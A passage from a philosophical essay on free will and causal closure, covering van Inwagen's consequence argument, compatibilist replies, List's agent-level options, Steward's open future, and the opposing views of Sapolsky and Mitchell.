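Natural selection favours useful beliefs, which are not always true. Mistaking a stick for a snake wastes a moment, while the opposite mistake can kill an animal, so a brain that often sees snakes where there are none may do well. Our ancestors' survival also did not depend on being right about quantum fields, so our confidence in physics has to come from measurement, checked calculations and criticism, which catch many of the errors that unaided brains make. We have to use our own reasoning to judge these methods, but people who believe in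 souls have to do the same.

A harder question is what makes a physical process count as reasoning. *popper contra computationalism* (2012) quotes Popper's claim that what makes a computer work by the standards of logic is "not a purely physical property". A simple circuit supports this claim, because physics fixes its voltages but not which logical operation they represent. Suppose its output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. If a high voltage means "true", the circuit computes "and". If a low voltage means "true", it computes "or", because its output is low whenever at least one input is low.

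The people who build and use a calculator settle what its states mean. A brain has no such users, and philosophers disagree about what makes one of its states a belief about rain, though a history of selection and learning is one candidate. But the circuit's voltages are the same however we interpret them, and *σ* was never part of physics in the argument from closure, so Popper's point doesn't undermine that argument.

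### Believing otherwise

A calculator does not choose its answer, and Ellis thinks that scientists must choose between theories. Chevarie-Cossette constructs an argument that supports him:

1. If people can never do or believe anything other than what they do, they have no obligations, because "ought" implies "can".
2. Without obligations, nobody can be irrational, since being irrational means failing to believe as one should.
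3. If nobody can be irrational, nobody can be rational either.

*Therefore, if people can never do or believe otherwise, nobody rationally believes anything, including this.*

The argument claims only that rational belief in general requires people to have alternatives. It allows that some rational beliefs are unavoidable, such as most people's belief that 2 + 2 = 4.

The argument's weakest point is the principle that "ought" implies "can". A dean who misses a meeting because of a car accident has still failed to meet an obligation, though with a good excuse. A man who cannot stop believing contradictions still seems irrational. Chevarie-Cossette concludes that people who deny free will must either give up the principle or accept that people have alternatives. A defender of closure can do either, but accepting alternatives requires explaining how someone can have them if physics fixes what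 they do.

### The consequence argument

Hobbes gave the first clear statement of the argument from determinism against free will in 1655, according to Herzberg and von Wachter (2019), in *Causality, Free Will, and Divine Action*. The best-known modern version is the consequence argument, which Peter van Inwagen developed in the 1970s and 1980s:

1. If determinism is true, everything we do is a consequence of the laws of nature and the state of the world before we were born.
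2. Neither the laws nor that earlier state is up to us.
3. Therefore nothing we do is up to us.

If the argument from closure holds in its deterministic form, it establishes the first step. The second step is hard to deny. Most of the dispute is about whether the conclusion follows and what "up to us" means.

Van Inwagen originally relied on a rule that turned out to be invalid. Suppose you could toss a coin but leave it in your pocket. You have no choice about it not landing heads, because you couldn't have made it land heads, and the same is true of tails. The rule implies that you also have no choice about it landing neither heads nor tails. But you do, since you could have tossed it. Van Inwagen accepted this example and repaired the rule, so the main challenge remains.

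*Compatibilists* hold that people can be free even if determinism is true. Some say that "you could have left the umbrella" means you would have left it if you had wanted to. This can be true in a deterministic world, because it describes what would have happened if things had been slightly different. But this analysis is too simple, because someone with a paralysing fear of spiders might pick one up if they wanted to, yet cannot want to. Other compatibilists therefore ask whether a person's actions respond to reasons. You took the umbrella because of the forecast, and would have left it if the forecast had been dry. The person with the phobia would refuse to touch the spider whatever reasons they had.

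The philosopher David Lewis replied to van Inwagen in 1981 by distinguishing two abilities. The first is the ability to break a law of nature, for instance by throwing a stone faster than light, which nobody has. The second is the ability to do something such that, if you did it, the past or the laws would have been slightly different. You may have this weaker ability even in a deterministic world, and Lewis thought that leaving the umbrella requires only this one.

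I think compatibilists describe a kind of control that causal closure leaves intact. They do not show that anyone could have acted differently given exactly the same past and laws. People who think freedom requires that ability will say compatibilists are describing something other than freedom.

### Options at the level of agents

List also finds the compatibilist account too weak. He thinks free will requires acting intentionally, having more than one option, and doing what one does because of one's intentions. In his view, the sciences of human behaviour should settle whether people have options. If two taxi drivers each take a passenger to a different station on request, a physical description of the trips would hardly reveal what they have in common. We can easily explain the similarity if each driver understood the request and chose to comply. List argues that because we cannot explain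 behaviour without treating people as choosing between options, we should accept that the options are real, just as physicists accept that electrons are real.

List's reply to the consequence argument relies on higher-level indeterminism, the claim that an agent's psychological state can allow several actions even if the particles allow only one. This indeterminism does not obviously give the agent more control. If someone's beliefs and wishes leave the decision about the umbrella open, a physical detail they know nothing about settles it. List answers that having options is different from behaving randomly, and that agents are in control if they endorse what they do and would not have done it without intending to. But a compatibilist could say the same without any indeterminism. List also concedes that if people's psychological states determined everything they do, free will of this kind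 would not exist. That is odd, because people could then lose their freedom by always acting on their best reasons.

In Physics World, Philip Ball argues that if physics ruled out choice, psychology and game theory would be no better than studies of the paranormal. The closure argument does not imply this. If people buy more umbrellas after a forecast of rain, the forecast makes a difference to sales, even if the particles allowed only one outcome each day.

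### Why chance does not give control

If physics fixes only probabilities, the consequence argument fails at its first step, because the past and the laws do not entail what anyone does. This does not necessarily give people control over what they do.

Van Inwagen, who believes in free will, devised a thought experiment that suggests chance does not give people more control over their choices. Suppose someone has a 70 per cent chance of taking an umbrella, and God returns the world to the moment before the decision a thousand times. The person takes the umbrella about 700 times and leaves it about 300 times. Their wishes, memories and reasoning up to that moment are the same every time, so none of these explains why a replay went one way rather than the other. Chance can even reduce control, since a person who has decided they must stay dry would be better off with no chance of leaving the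 umbrella than with a 30 per cent chance.

Steward (2022), in *Laws Loosened*, presents the problem as a dilemma, although she thinks free will requires an open future. Either the agent controls the microscopic chance events, in which case we need to know how, or the agent's actions depend on chance events the agent doesn't control. She discusses Robert Kane's proposal that when someone struggles with temptation, their neural networks amplify quantum chance, so that they could either resist or give in. She objects that the person still has no influence over which quantum event occurs. Kane briefly suggests that a whole network might influence its parts, but he never extends this to quantum events. If the argument from closure is right, such an influence would not help, because the network's state is part of the microstate that fixes the chances.

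### Steward's open future

Steward rejects both forms of step 2. She asks why a law must either determine everything that happens or fix its exact chances, and suggests that some events may be lawless in certain respects. Beebee (2014), in *Radical indeterminism and top-down causation*, explains that for Steward the laws limit what people and other animals can do, but fix neither what they will do nor how likely it is. On her view, the animal itself settles what it does. Steward does not believe that animals such as goats have souls, and she accepts that an animal's state at any moment supervenes on its physical state. But she thinks that if earlier microscopic conditions made each later state necessary, the whole animal would have nothing left to cause.

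Beebee replies that top-down control is compatible with determinism at the lower level. Steward says that a car can demolish a wall even though facts about its speed and mass also explain the damage. Beebee asks why we can't say the same of an agent whose movements have sufficient microscopic causes. Steward also counts a whirlpool's effect on its water molecules as top-down causation. But an isolated whirlpool could be deterministic, and it would be strange if that stopped it from carrying the water around. Steward's account of top-down causation also seems to require only that microscopic conditions do not make outcomes *necessary*. Outcomes with fixed probabilities would meet that requirement, so she needs a further argument that some events have chances that nothing fixes.

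These objections seem right to me. It is also unclear why a person would control an event without a definite chance any more than one with a 70 per cent chance. But Beebee acknowledges that how demanding we should be depends on what we already believe. Someone who accepts step 2 would have to give up much more to accept Steward's view than someone who, like Cartwright, already doubts that laws cover everything that happens.

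### Sapolsky and Mitchell

In *Determined* (2023), the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky argues that nobody has free will. He traces behaviour back from the neurons that produced it, through hormones, childhood and genes, to culture and evolution, and finds no point at which a person controlled the causes that made them who they are. He challenges his opponents to find a neuron whose activity was independent of this history. He argues that neither chaos nor emergence provides free will, and that quantum chance would at best make behaviour random. He concludes that nobody deserves blame or praise, although society may still have to restrain dangerous people.

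Closure supports part of the argument that no one deserves blame, because it rules out a non-physical self that could intervene in physical history. But the argument also needs a moral premise, roughly that people are responsible for an action only if they are responsible for whatever made them do it. That premise leads to a regress that no finite being could escape, even one with a soul. Compatibilists reject the premise, and facts about particles can't settle whether they are right.

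Sapolsky's view is not self-defeating, however. As Chevarie-Cossette points out, a person can be justified in a belief without having chosen the causes of their ability to reason. Ellis tells a story in which the physicist Anton Zeilinger slapped a man who kept insisting that there is no free will. When the man asked why, Zeilinger replied that the question was not legitimate on the man's own theory. But the man could consistently ask what had caused the slap and try to prevent another. If he agreed with Sapolsky, he could not consistently claim that Zeilinger deserved blame.

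Kevin Mitchell, who later wrote with Potter and Ellis against determinism, defends free will in *Free Agents* (2023). He argues that physics leaves the future partly open and that evolution produced creatures that use this openness to act for their own reasons. Noise in the nervous system can help generate possible actions, and the animal then selects one based on its goals and what it has learned. On this view, a person's history gives them reasons of their own, so it doesn't undermine their agency.

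Mitchell's account of selection explains how an animal can control what it does much better than an appeal to chance alone. But it's not clear that this control needs an open future. A chess program can use a deterministic formula to generate a varied, random-looking list of moves, then evaluate them and play the best. It would choose just as well as a program that got its list from quantum chance.
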